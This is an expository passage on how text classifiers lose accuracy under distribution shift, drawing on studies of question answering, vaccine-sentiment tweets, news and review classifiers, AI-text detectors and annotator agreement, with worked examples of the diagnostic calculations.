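An older study of a different task avoided this problem by changing the source of the texts and keeping the labelling procedure the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, worked with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers each question by selecting a stretch of text from the passage, so this is not classification, where it would choose from a few categories. The F1 score also has a different meaning here. It measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, averaged over all questions.

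The researchers built four new test sets, from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. For each one they followed the original procedure closely, recruiting paid workers with the same qualifications on the same website, giving them the same instructions and time per task, and using passages of similar length to the originals. They then ran about 100 existing models on the new questions. Three members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training examples.

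| New test set | Average model loss, F1 points | Average human loss, F1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row is a control. Its passages come from the same source as the original ones, so its losses show only the effect of repeating the procedure. People's scores fell almost as much on the new Wikipedia passages as on the Amazon reviews, which suggests that people found the reviews hardly more difficult. Models lost about 16 points more on the reviews than on the new Wikipedia passages.

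The labelling procedure was the same and people still did well, so new definitions and unclear questions cannot explain most of the models' loss. Miller and colleagues found that differences in the types of answer predicted a loss of only two or three points on Reddit, where the actual loss was 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted about two. Removing faulty questions from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1 points. The remaining explanation is domain change, in which the text itself differs but the correct answers are still determined in the same way. The researchers could not explain why the loss was so much smaller on the New York Times than on Reddit or Amazon.

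*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) later tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets and still found large drops in performance. As in Fomin's experiments, methods meant to improve robustness brought no clear improvement. Models that answered from instructions or a few examples, without further training on SQuAD, did better on the other datasets than models trained on SQuAD with the same SQuAD score. However, the best model trained on SQuAD did about as well on the other datasets as the best model without that training, so skipping the training reduced the drop but did not raise the best score on those datasets.

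The same design would work for prompts, although the losses of question-answering models in 2020 do not predict those of a prompt classifier. One team could relabel a random sample from every source under a single written definition of a malicious prompt, then repeat Fomin's test with the new labels. Any part of the gap that disappeared would have come from differences in labelling. If a second team labelled the same prompts and agreed with the first about equally often on every source, differences in ambiguity between sources could not explain the remaining gap.

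### Predicting the loss before deployment

Leave-one-source-out testing is useful for planning only if it predicts performance on a truly new source. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested this with 103,438 recordings of heart activity from five medical sources. They set one source aside as the new one and used the other four to predict the AUC on it, once with ordinary cross-validation and once by leaving out each of the four in turn. They repeated this for all five sources and four types of model.

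On heart recordings, ordinary cross-validation overestimated AUC by 4 to 11 points on average, depending on the model. Leave-one-source-out testing had an average error of 3 points or less. Individual predictions were much less reliable, and their errors had a standard deviation of 3 to 14 points. Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic because it never tests a model on an unfamiliar source, a reason that also applies to text classifiers.

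A developer should report the score for each source as well as the average. In Fomin's main experiment, the classifier averaged 81% accuracy across the 17 left-out sources, but the scores ranged from 43% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Both extremes came from sources containing only attacks or only harmless prompts. For such a source, accuracy is either the share of attacks detected or the share of harmless prompts let through, so a high score doesn't measure how often the classifier makes the other kind of error.

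The predicted accuracy also depends on which sources are left out of training. AdvBench and another source, HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, average accuracy on them was 71%. When both were left out together, it was 45%. If two sources are very similar, leaving out only one tests the classifier on text much like its training data. For developers who expect a new kind of text, leaving out the whole group is a better test.

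The telephone company could use the test before extending its classifier to social media. Suppose it has labelled messages from email, web forms and chat, and the classifier scores 85% on held-out messages from all three. Trained on two sources and tested on the third, it scores 81%, 78% and 74%. The company should then expect a score in the 70s or low 80s on social media, and perhaps lower, since three sources are a small sample and public posts may differ more from these sources than the sources differ from one another. If the classifier then scores 77% on a labelled sample from social media, domain change is enough to explain the loss. If it scores 50%, the company should also check for software faults and labelling differences before it collects new training data.

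## A vaccine-opinion classifier when COVID-19 arrived

A classifier can also lose accuracy on a source it was trained on when people there start writing about something new. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, measured this on Twitter before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The researchers collected 57.5 million English tweets that contained words such as "vaccine", posted between July 2017 and October 2020. Annotators judged whether the author of each tweet in a random selection had a positive, neutral or negative attitude to vaccines. Each tweet got the label chosen by the majority of its three annotators. Of the 11,893 labelled tweets, 46% were positive, 36% neutral and 18% negative.

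The researchers divided these tweets into 13 periods of 90 days and drew 400 training tweets and 150 test tweets from each. They trained each model on four consecutive periods, or 1,600 tweets from 360 days, and tested it on the last of those periods and every later one. They then moved forward one period and trained the next model. Because all the models had the same amount of training data, an older model's lower score cannot come from a smaller training set. Each test set contained only about 27 negative tweets, too few for a reliable score, so the researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with new random draws.

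They used two types of model, FastText and BERT. FastText is a simple model that learns an embedding for each word and averages the embeddings in a tweet. BERT had learned from a large amount of general text before this training.

### A loss, a recovery and a larger loss

The first FastText model started with a macro F1 of 0.42, and later ones started at around 0.50. The first model soon lost 5–10% of its starting score, recovered fully in autumn 2019, and then fell to about 20% below its starting score in early 2020. That left it at about 0.34, hardly better than random guessing, which would score about 0.32 with these class proportions. The BERT models scored higher throughout but lost a similar share of their starting scores at similar times.

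The recovery is surprising because the model was a year old by then and nobody had retrained it. Müller and Salathé attribute it to that autumn's tweets being unusually easy to classify. Newly trained models also scored highest then, and the scores of new models fell abruptly in January 2020. Part of the rise and fall would therefore have affected a model of any age.

Comparing old and new models on the same test tweets better isolates the effect of a model's age. The older models generally did worse in this comparison too. But even the newest model in early 2020 was trained mostly on pre-pandemic tweets, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the new topic.

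### How a new topic causes errors

Take a very simple classifier that adds up a score for each word. From tweets written in 2018 it has learned +2 for "protect" and "safe", −2 for "autism" and "poison", and 0 for most other words. It answers "positive" if the total is above zero, "negative" if it is below zero, and "neutral" otherwise. Here are three invented tweets from 2020:

| Tweet | Total | Classifier's answer | Author's attitude |
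|---|---|---|---|
| "No mRNA for me" | 0 | neutral | negative |
| "My immune system will protect me better than Pfizer" | +2 | positive | negative |
| "I've had every other vaccine, but I'm waiting to see if this one is safe" | +2 | positive | hesitant |

The important word in the first tweet never appeared in training, so the classifier has no score for it. The second tweet uses "protect", which appeared in training in praise of vaccines, but people now also use it to argue against them. The third author's opinion doesn't fit any of the old classes well, but the classifier has to choose one. Annotators have the same difficulty, so the tweet's label may also be unreliable.

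Unlike this toy classifier, BERT takes word order into account and can break an unfamiliar word into pieces. But it learned general English from text written before the pandemic. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT with a version that had also learned from unlabelled tweets about COVID-19. On one collection from late 2020, training on the oldest tweets and testing on the newest gave a lower macro F1 than a random split, by 16 points for ordinary BERT and 11 for the version that had learned from COVID-19 tweets.

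Some of that difference is probably leakage, since Mu and colleagues found near-identical tweets on both sides of the random splits. They also describe a tweet on a new topic, a complaint that "vaccine passes" restrict freedom of movement. A model misclassified it when trained only on older tweets but classified it correctly when trained on a random split. Yet the date split did not lower the two COVID-19 models' overall scores on the collection that contains this tweet.

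### Four possible explanations

Müller and Salathé compared four properties of their data with the changes in the scores. The first was class balance, because models tend to do badly on rare classes. The classes were most unequal in size at first and became steadily more equal, so imbalance cannot explain why starting scores fell in 2020.

Next came annotator agreement, which they measured with Fleiss' kappa:

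(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means annotators agreed no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Kappa rose from 0.37 to almost 0.45 and fell to 0.36 in mid-2020, closely matching the changes in the starting scores. When annotators disagree about what a tweet means, both the training and test labels are less consistent. The inconsistent test labels also affect old models' scores, because the researchers tested those models on the same tweets from 2020. Some of the 20% loss may therefore come from unreliable test labels.

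The third property was the variety of the text. A BERT model that had not trained on these tweets turned each one into 1,024 numbers, and the researchers calculated how widely the numbers varied. They suggest that less varied tweets are harder to tell apart. Variety declined towards 2020, when starting scores fell. But variety was highest at the beginning, when the first model had the lowest starting score, so it is a weaker explanation than annotator agreement.

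Finally, they averaged those numbers over all the tweets in each training window and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Windows from February 2019 to February 2020 were similar to one another but differed from those of 2018 and of mid-2020. This matches the losses, which were small during 2019 and larger before and after. Some of the similarity arises because neighbouring windows share three of their four periods. Even so, only this one of the four properties followed the later losses well.

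### Losses on negative tweets

F1 fell mainly for negative tweets and hardly changed for positive and neutral ones. Müller and Salathé offer two explanations. Opponents of vaccination may have changed their topics faster than other people, and similarity did change more for negative and neutral tweets than for positive ones. Or the models may have learned the negative class less well from the start, because only about 290 of 1,600 training tweets were negative. With so few examples, even a modest change in topic can produce tweets that the training data didn't cover.

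Poddar, Mondal and colleagues (2021), in *Winds of Change*, examined what vaccine opponents were writing about. They used a classifier to find users who mostly posted against vaccines, then sorted those users' tweets into eight themes. Four of them show the pattern:

| Theme | 2018–19 | 2020 | January–March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health concerns | 19.0% | 15.1% | 18.3% |
| Drug companies' motives | 17.4% | 13.3% | 9.9% |
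| Vaccines do not work | 8.6% | 13.8% | 16.2% |
| Development was rushed | 8.3% | 12.3% | 11.9% |

All eight themes existed before the pandemic, but their shares and vocabulary changed. Under health concerns, for example, people first wrote about measles vaccines and autism, and later about fetal cells and altered DNA. If a classifier had learned "autism" as a sign of opposition, the word would be of little use to it in 2021.

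The same researchers' results also show that an older classifier can still work during a pandemic. They took a BERT model that had already learned from unlabelled COVID-19 tweets and trained it on a large set of vaccine tweets labelled before the pandemic. It reached a macro F1 of 0.72 on a collection from late 2020, compared with 0.77 for the same type of model trained and tested within that collection. On a third collection, from January 2020 to March 2021, the model trained on pre-pandemic labels scored 0.58, and the one trained on labels from late 2020 scored 0.48. The pre-pandemic set was more than six times as large, and different people had labelled each collection. Such differences can apparently matter more than whether the labelled tweets mention COVID-19.

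### A decline that the old model missed

Researchers often use such classifiers to follow public opinion, so Müller and Salathé also tested how an outdated model affects the result. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 for a positive, neutral or negative prediction and averaged the scores by week. They produced one series of averages with a model trained in August 2018 and never updated, and another with models retrained every 90 days.

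With FastText, the retrained models showed sentiment falling from mid-2019 and further in 2020. The old model showed a slight rise until 2019 and then no change. By the end, its average was 0.3 higher than that of the retrained models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Labeling 15% of all tweets positive when they were negative could produce an error of that size. The old BERT model showed the first decline in 2019 but then also diverged from its retrained versions, by a smaller amount.

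The retrained models are an imperfect standard because their own scores were mediocre. Their training data also had more recent class proportions. A model trained on few negative tweets tends to predict that class too rarely when it becomes more common, so label shift may account for part of the 0.3 points. Counting the human labels in a random sample from each period would measure the decline directly.

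### Separating new topics from changed meanings

The study does not establish whether the models failed because the tweets were new or because the correct labels for similar tweets had changed. Müller and Salathé write that covariate shift and concept shift are very difficult, if not impossible, to separate in practice, and they treat the two as one effect. The similarity check supports covariate shift, but it compares only the texts, not the labels given to similar texts.

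Meanings can change quickly in a crisis. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 200,000 Bangla comments from seven weeks around the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Models trained on earlier phases lost 19 to 28 points of macro F1 on later ones, although the language and platforms were the same. The researchers report that some comments sounded positive in one phase and sarcastic in another. But the first phase supplied only 4,710 of about 140,000 training comments, so part of the loss may come from smaller training sets. In a separate test, giving the models the post that each comment replied to raised scores by 7 to 11 points, which suggests that some apparent changes in meaning come from missing context.

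To tell concept shift from labelling drift, researchers can have current annotators relabel old tweets, mixed with new ones and with the dates hidden. Suppose someone wrote "not getting the vaccine this year" in 2018, probably about flu. Today's annotators may read it as a refusal of the COVID-19 vaccine and choose a different label. If they return to the old label once they see the date, the meaning of the words has changed, which is concept shift. If they still choose a different label, the cause is more likely labelling drift, because the author's attitude in 2018 cannot have changed since. Some disagreement is normal, so the researchers should compare how often the new labels differ from the old ones with how often the original annotators disagreed with one another.

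A second test compares errors on old and new topics. Suppose the classifier was right on 70% of tweets before the pandemic and the company running it labels 1,000 random tweets afterwards:

| Topic | Share of new sample | Accuracy before | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, flu and other old topics | 40% | 70% | 68% |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 60% | none to test | 50% |

Overall accuracy is now 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50 = 57.2%, a fall of 12.8 points. Two points come from lower accuracy on the old topics, which could be chance in a sample of 400. The other 10.8 points, 0.6 × (68 − 50), come from the new topic. In this example the company should label more tweets about COVID-19 and retrain. If accuracy on measles and flu had also fallen to 50%, the new topic could not explain the loss, and the most likely causes would be changed meanings or changed labelling.

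Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a general version of this calculation. Its basis is that P(y|x) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of a text before and after the change, they give it a weight proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large only when the text is common in both. The change in error on these shared texts measures concept shift. The remaining loss comes from the mix of texts, either because difficult familiar ones became more frequent or because new ones appeared. The method has the same limit as the table. Nobody labelled tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in 2018, so no calculation can show whether people would have labelled them differently then.

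Evaluators should also compare errors class by class, as Müller and Salathé did. *It's about Time* (2023), a study of rumour detection, likewise suggests that changes over time affect particular classes more than the whole dataset. Per-class recall is the best metric for this comparison because label shift does not affect it.

### Detecting topics and classes that training did not cover

*A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) also uses COVID-19 as its opening example. A news classifier trained before the pandemic has to file every article about COVID-19 under an old subject. An open-set classifier can instead label such articles "unknown". A common design does this when a text's embedding is too far from the centre of every known class.

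*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) distinguishes three errors an open-set classifier can make. It can accept a text from an unknown class, reject a text from a known class, or accept a text from a known class but assign it to the wrong one. A stricter acceptance threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. The right threshold depends on how many texts from unknown classes will arrive, which developers rarely know in advance.

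*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much new classes can lower accuracy. The researchers trained an English BERT model on four subjects and tested it on collections with 7, 10 and 14 subjects. Accuracy on the original four stayed above 99%, but overall accuracy fell from 57% to 40% and then 28.5%, because the model could only assign the original subjects and so misclassified every text on a new one. The researchers also built a system that groups unusual texts into new classes and retrains on them. It raised overall accuracy on the largest test to 43%, but accuracy on the original subjects fell to 91%. At each stage, the system treated the most unusual 15% of texts as new, although new subjects made up 43% of the first test.

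The vaccine tweets pose a different problem because their topic was new, but most still belonged to one of the old classes. A classifier that answered "unknown" would avoid some errors but wouldn't identify the opinions in those tweets. Sending them to annotators and training on the resulting labels is more useful.

To find them, developers can look for new vocabulary as well as low confidence. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) reports that texts with new terminology formed small clusters, which the model's uncertainty and general changes in the text captured only weakly. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose yes/no questions about what might be changing in a stream of text. In one test, they raised the share of restaurant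 reviews that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The system arrived at a question about ambience and detected the change sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. Zhou and colleagues warn that a topic found this way may only accompany the real cause, so someone still has to label a sample and check whether the errors are concentrated in that topic.

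## News and review classifiers tested over 18 years

The vaccine classifier lost accuracy when a new topic arrived suddenly, but most classifiers face slower change, as products, public figures and phrases come and go. This slower change does not always make a model less accurate, though engineers often assume it will. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) tested classifiers on newspaper articles from 1987 to 2004 and product reviews from 2001 to 2018. As the years passed, the same type of model got worse at sorting articles by newspaper section but better at recognising negative reviews. On both tasks, a model trained on newer labels did better than the old one.

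### A grid of training years and test years

Agarwal and Nenkova trained a separate model on each period and tested it on every later period. Their smallest dataset shows how this works. It has 2,000 tweets from each year between 2014 and 2019, in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. The model has to find the names, so it labels words instead of whole tweets, but the method is the same for both. These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT that learned from more text:

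| Test year | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | | | |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

Each column shows how one model performed over time, as if a company had deployed it and never updated it. Each row shows how models of different ages performed on the same tweets. Every model was trained on a single year of tweets, so the newer models had more recent training data but not more of it.

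Two averages summarise the grid. If M(i, j) is the score on period j of a model trained on period i, then

deterioration score = average of M(i, j + 1) − M(i, j)

adaptation score = average of M(i + 1, j) − M(i, j)

A negative deterioration score means models got worse as they aged, and a positive adaptation score means newer training data helped. In this grid, the ten deterioration scores average +3.5 and the ten adaptation scores average +0.8. Agarwal and Nenkova also calculate versions that cover longer gaps, where slow changes are easier to see. These compare each score in the grid with the same model's first score, or with the oldest model's score on the same tweets.

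Many earlier studies tested models of several ages on one fixed year, which gives a single row of the grid. This can show how much retraining helps, but not whether any model got worse over time.

### How one unusual year changes the result

All of the improvement with age suggested by the deterioration score of +3.5 comes from 2019, when every model scored about ten points higher than on tweets from 2018. Without the 2019 row, the average is −0.7. A company testing its 2014 model would have seen almost no change between tweets from 2015 and 2018, but a gain of ten points by 2019.

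The texts on a platform can change abruptly for reasons unrelated to language. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 were longer and contained more names than earlier ones. Comparing scores from 2017 and 2018 therefore mixes the effect of the new limit with the effect of the model's age. The limit cannot explain the jump in 2019 by itself, because tweets were already longer in 2018, when scores were slightly lower. Something else must have made the 2019 tweets easier or their labels more consistent.

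Comparisons within a row are much less sensitive to this problem, because an easy year raises the scores of both old and new models. Leaving out 2019 changes the average gain over the oldest model only from 1.4 to 1.6 points. A single row can still give the wrong impression of a method. Agarwal and Nenkova tried to update old models by training them further on unlabelled new tweets, which appeared to work well on the 2019 tweets but gave inconsistent results for other years.

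### News sections and review sentiment

For the longer comparison, Agarwal and Nenkova divided the articles and the reviews into six three-year periods with equal numbers of texts. The models received the first 50 words of each text. News models sorted articles into eight categories, such as sports and business, and the table gives their macro F1. Review models separated reviews with three stars or fewer from the rest, and the table gives F1 for these negative reviews, which make up about a fifth of the data.

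Besides RoBERTa, the table includes two versions of a smaller network. One started with GloVe word embeddings, which were learned from a large amount of web text. The other started with random embeddings, so it had to learn them from the labelled texts alone.

| Task and model | Oldest model, first test | Oldest model, last test | Newest model, last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
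| News, GloVe | 73.0 | 68.4 | 78.1 |
| News, no pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Reviews, GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 |
| Reviews, no pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |

For news, the oldest model was trained on articles from 1987–89 and tested on articles from 1990–92 and 2002–04. The newest was trained on articles from 1999–2001. With RoBERTa, the oldest news model lost six points between the earlier and later tests, while the oldest review model gained four. Averaged over the whole grid, the change from each model's first score was −3.7 for news and +2.5 for reviews. Time alone is therefore not enough to make a classifier worse.

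Pretraining made a large difference on news, where the smaller network lost 11.7 points without it and 4.6 with GloVe. This is likely because GloVe gives a word such as "website" an embedding similar to those of other computing terms, even if the word never appeared in the training articles. The evidence is weaker on reviews. The oldest model without pretraining lost 3.9 points, but the average over the grid was only −0.2, too small to distinguish from chance.

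RoBERTa's pretraining text ran to about 2019, so it included language from the test years, which a classifier launched in 1990 could not have had. Agarwal and Nenkova found little sign that this overlap mattered. GloVe dates from 2014, before the last period of reviews, yet the scores of models using it still rose slightly on average on those reviews. The news models lost accuracy even though their pretraining text covered the test years.

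The news labels may also have changed. They come from the newspaper's own records, so if editors began sending some kinds of story to a different section, the old model would score lower because it had learned the old practice.

### The retraining test

An old model's score can change because the texts have become easier or harder for any model, or because the old model has fallen behind what a fresh one could do. A fresh model is one of the same type trained on recent labels. If the lag is the fresh model's score minus the old model's score on the same texts, then

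change in old model's score = change in fresh model's score − lag

This holds because the old model was itself fresh at its first test, when the lag was zero. For the RoBERTa models in the table, the calculation is:

News: −6.0 = 2.4 − 8.4

Reviews: +4.0 = 9.0 − 5.0

The old news model scored 8.4 points below fresh models. This gap was larger than the six-point fall in its own score because fresh models did slightly better on the later articles. The old review model scored five points below fresh models even though its own score had risen, so a company that monitored only that score would have seen no reason to retrain.

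The same logic gives a test for a deployed classifier. The company labels a random sample of recent texts, trains a fresh model on part of it and scores both models on the rest. Suppose the old model scored 85% on held-out texts before launch and now scores 70%:

| Fresh model on new texts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 84% | The old model is out of date |
| 71% | The new texts are harder or their labels are noisier |
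| 78% | Both: about eight points from the old model's age and seven from harder texts or noisier labels |

If both models do badly, measuring how often annotators agree can help distinguish hard texts from careless labelling. The vaccine classifier resembled the last row, because newly trained models' scores also fell in January 2020.

The test is unreliable if the fresh model has too few labels. Suppose the telephone company trained its old model on 10,000 messages, and the model's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 76%. The company can afford to label only 1,000 new messages for training, and the fresh model scores 77%. The new messages may be harder, or the fresh model may have had too little training data. To check, the company can train another model on 1,000 of the old messages and test it on other old messages. If that model scores 78%, then 1,000 labels give about the same accuracy on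 old and new messages. This means the new messages are only slightly harder, and most of the nine-point loss comes from the old model being out of date.

Labelling every recent message by machine does not solve this problem. Agarwal and Nenkova had an old model label new texts, then trained another model on those labels together with the original ones. With RoBERTa, this gained 1.4 points on reviews and 1.0 on news, compared with 2.5 and 5.8 for new human labels. The method improves accuracy a little without new human labels, but the new model also learns the old one's mistakes, so it is a poor substitute for a fresh model in the test.

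The result also does not show why the old model is out of date. A fresh model learns whatever is in the recent data, whether that is new vocabulary, new meanings, a new annotator's habits or text garbled by a software fault. After labelling drift, for example, the fresh model would score much higher just by agreeing with the new labels. The company should therefore rule out software faults and labelling drift before it retrains.

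Finally, the company should split the new labels by date, for example by training on September and October and testing on November. Otherwise the fresh model has an unfair advantage, because it is tested on texts about the same events as its training texts.

### Networks that fit closely and networks that last

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used a similar grid to test whether some kinds of network lose less accuracy over time than others. They trained each model on all the data up to a cutoff date, as companies often do when retraining. Newer models therefore had more data as well as newer data, so comparing models on one test period mixes the effects of quantity and recency. They also tested each model on held-out texts from its own period, which Agarwal and Nenkova did not do.

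One task was to predict the number of stars from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. The researchers squared each error, averaged the squares for each star level and then averaged the levels, so that the many five-star reviews did not dominate. Most of the networks took RoBERTa's embeddings as input and learned only how to combine them. These results show the pattern:

| Model | Error in its own period | Average error in later periods | Increase |
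|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, which reads words in order | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Network that averages the embeddings | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.077 |
| DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model with only a new output layer | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit their own period most closely tend to lose the most accuracy. They suggest that such networks rely on details of wording that soon change. But the recurrent network in the table still had the lowest average error on later reviews, and the model whose error increased least was the least accurate. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, however, recurrent networks had a higher average error on later reviews (1.10) than networks that average the embeddings (0.99).

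These review models got worse over time, whereas the old review models in the 18-year study improved. When each study starts measuring may explain part of the difference. For models with a cutoff in mid-2023, average error on reviews from the rest of that year was 0.04 to 0.08 higher, depending on the type of network. If some of the loss occurs as soon as the training data ends, Agarwal and Nenkova would have missed it, because their first test already uses a later period. The studies also cover different years and use different measures, so the results do not contradict each other.

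The other text task was to sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. Most models lost about three points of AUC on later papers. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this small loss to the models having already learned each subject's vocabulary during pretraining. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on reviews, had the second-largest loss here, 6.5 points, so a model that is steady over time on one task may not be on another.

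### Language models and recent scores

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, applied the idea of a lag to language models themselves. They trained small models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and measured how well each one predicted text from every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, then

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

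Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year removes the effect of that year's difficulty, as the retraining test does. The remaining excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the training and test years, and it grew faster when an old model was tested on newer text than when a new model was tested on older text. Almost any change in language affects word prediction, but a classifier can ignore many of those changes, which may be why the old review model could improve even as language changed.

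The difficulty of a task also changes over time for models that were not trained on it. Thomas and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on dated questions. On later questions, the models scored lower at matching citations to scientific papers and higher at answering questions about news articles. The news articles end in 2020, six years before the models' release, so the models' age cannot explain the rise, and the later news questions must have been easier for them.

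Old scores are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Across 19 open models and 12 dated collections, the latest year's score differed from the next year's by 2.0 points on average, while the average of all earlier years differed from it by 3.1. Averaging past scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a task that sorts papers into 172 subjects, choosing by average past score would have meant picking a Llama model in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model was the best in ten of them.

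Recent labels are also better for training when the number of labels is fixed. Thomas and colleagues trained a Llama model to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability from its description. Taking all the training labels from the latest year, instead of spreading the same number over all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 points on average. The average gain was positive for every combination of test year and number of labels. Newer labels also helped in the 18-year study, even when the old model had not deteriorated.

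### Human writing that looks more like AI

Change can also affect one class much more than another. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained a classifier to detect AI-generated text, using sentences from scientific abstracts written in 2010 and AI-generated versions of such abstracts. They then tested it on abstracts up to 2020. Few people wrote with AI in those years, so the researchers could be confident that people had written the abstracts they treated as human.

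The detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-generated, and 26.6% of those from 2020. Its scores on AI-generated sentences stayed fairly stable, partly because the same four present-day models produced the AI text for every year by rewriting that year's abstracts. In practice, AI text also changes as the models that write it change. In a separate test, a detector trained on text from one language model caught only 55% of sentences from another.

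A method that estimates how much of a collection is AI-generated had the same problem. When trained on text from 2010, it estimated the AI-generated share of human-written sentences at 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years. A researcher using it to track the spread of AI writing would have mistaken a change in human writing for a rise in AI use.

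The retraining test is hard to apply here because it needs recent texts with reliable labels. Since 2022, developers have rarely been able to confirm that a person wrote all of a new text. They can pay people to write without AI, but Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing differs from ordinary writing. Ren and colleagues also trained a detector on known AI text and an unlabelled mixture from the test year. It recognised about 90% of human sentences in both 2010 and 2020, but it was worse at detecting AI text than the detector trained with labels for both human and AI text.

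## Sentiment classifiers built on 1.6 million labelled tweets

The retraining test compares two models against recent labels, so it works only if people labelled the texts consistently. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) shows what can happen when labelling is inconsistent. The researchers built sentiment classifiers, which sort texts by the writer's attitude, for 13 collections of tweets in European languages. More training data usually raises a classifier's score, but in several languages the score fell as they added data, and these falls had different causes even though they looked similar.

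Eighty-three annotators labelled over 1.6 million tweets from 2013 to 2015 as negative, neutral or positive, which took about 38 person-months. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. This let the researchers measure self-agreement (how consistently one person labels the same tweet) and inter-annotator agreement (how consistently different people do).

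### Krippendorff's alpha

They measured both with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here also treats a disagreement between positive and negative as worse than one between positive and neutral, by coding the labels as 1, 0 and −1 and squaring the difference between them.

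Suppose ten tweets each get two labels. The labels match on eight tweets, of which three are positive, three neutral and two negative. Of the other two tweets, one gets "positive" and "neutral", a squared difference of 1, and the other gets "positive" and "negative", a squared difference of 4. The observed disagreement is the average over the ten tweets, 5/10 = 0.5. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference between two labels drawn at random from all 20 (8 positive, 7 neutral and 5 negative), which is 1.32. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.32 = 0.62. If the last tweet had got "positive" and "neutral" instead, alpha would be 0.83, although the labels would still match on 80% of the tweets.

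The same formula can score a classifier by comparing its labels with the annotators' labels. Mozetič and colleagues sorted the tweets by posting date, then added them 10,000 at a time, running ten-fold cross-validation on all the tweets added so far. The classifier was always a support vector machine, which learns weights for words and word pairs. Each score covers old and new tweets together, so a fall means that the added tweets made the whole collection harder to predict. The scores do not measure how a deployed model's accuracy would change over time.

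### Falling scores in Spanish, German and Portuguese

In English the score rose as expected, from 0.422 to 0.516. These three languages behaved differently:

| | Spanish | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 275,588 | 109,130 | 157,393 |
| Who assigned them | One person, over 95% | Two people, over 90% | One person, all |
| Self-agreement of the main annotators | 0.244 | 0.590 and 0.760 | 0.609 |
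| Inter-annotator agreement | 0.12 | 0.34 | none to measure |
| Classifier's score on all the data | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The main Spanish annotator was barely consistent. Across the Spanish collection, when the same person labelled a tweet twice, the two labels matched 58% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. A classifier cannot learn a rule that the annotator did not follow, and Mozetič and colleagues call the Spanish labelling largely a waste of effort.

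The annotator's inconsistency explains why the score was low better than why it fell. If the annotator had been equally inconsistent throughout, more data should have left the score flat or raised it a little. The labels may have become worse over time, or the topics may also have changed. Calculating self-agreement for each month could show which of these happened, but the published figure covers the whole period.

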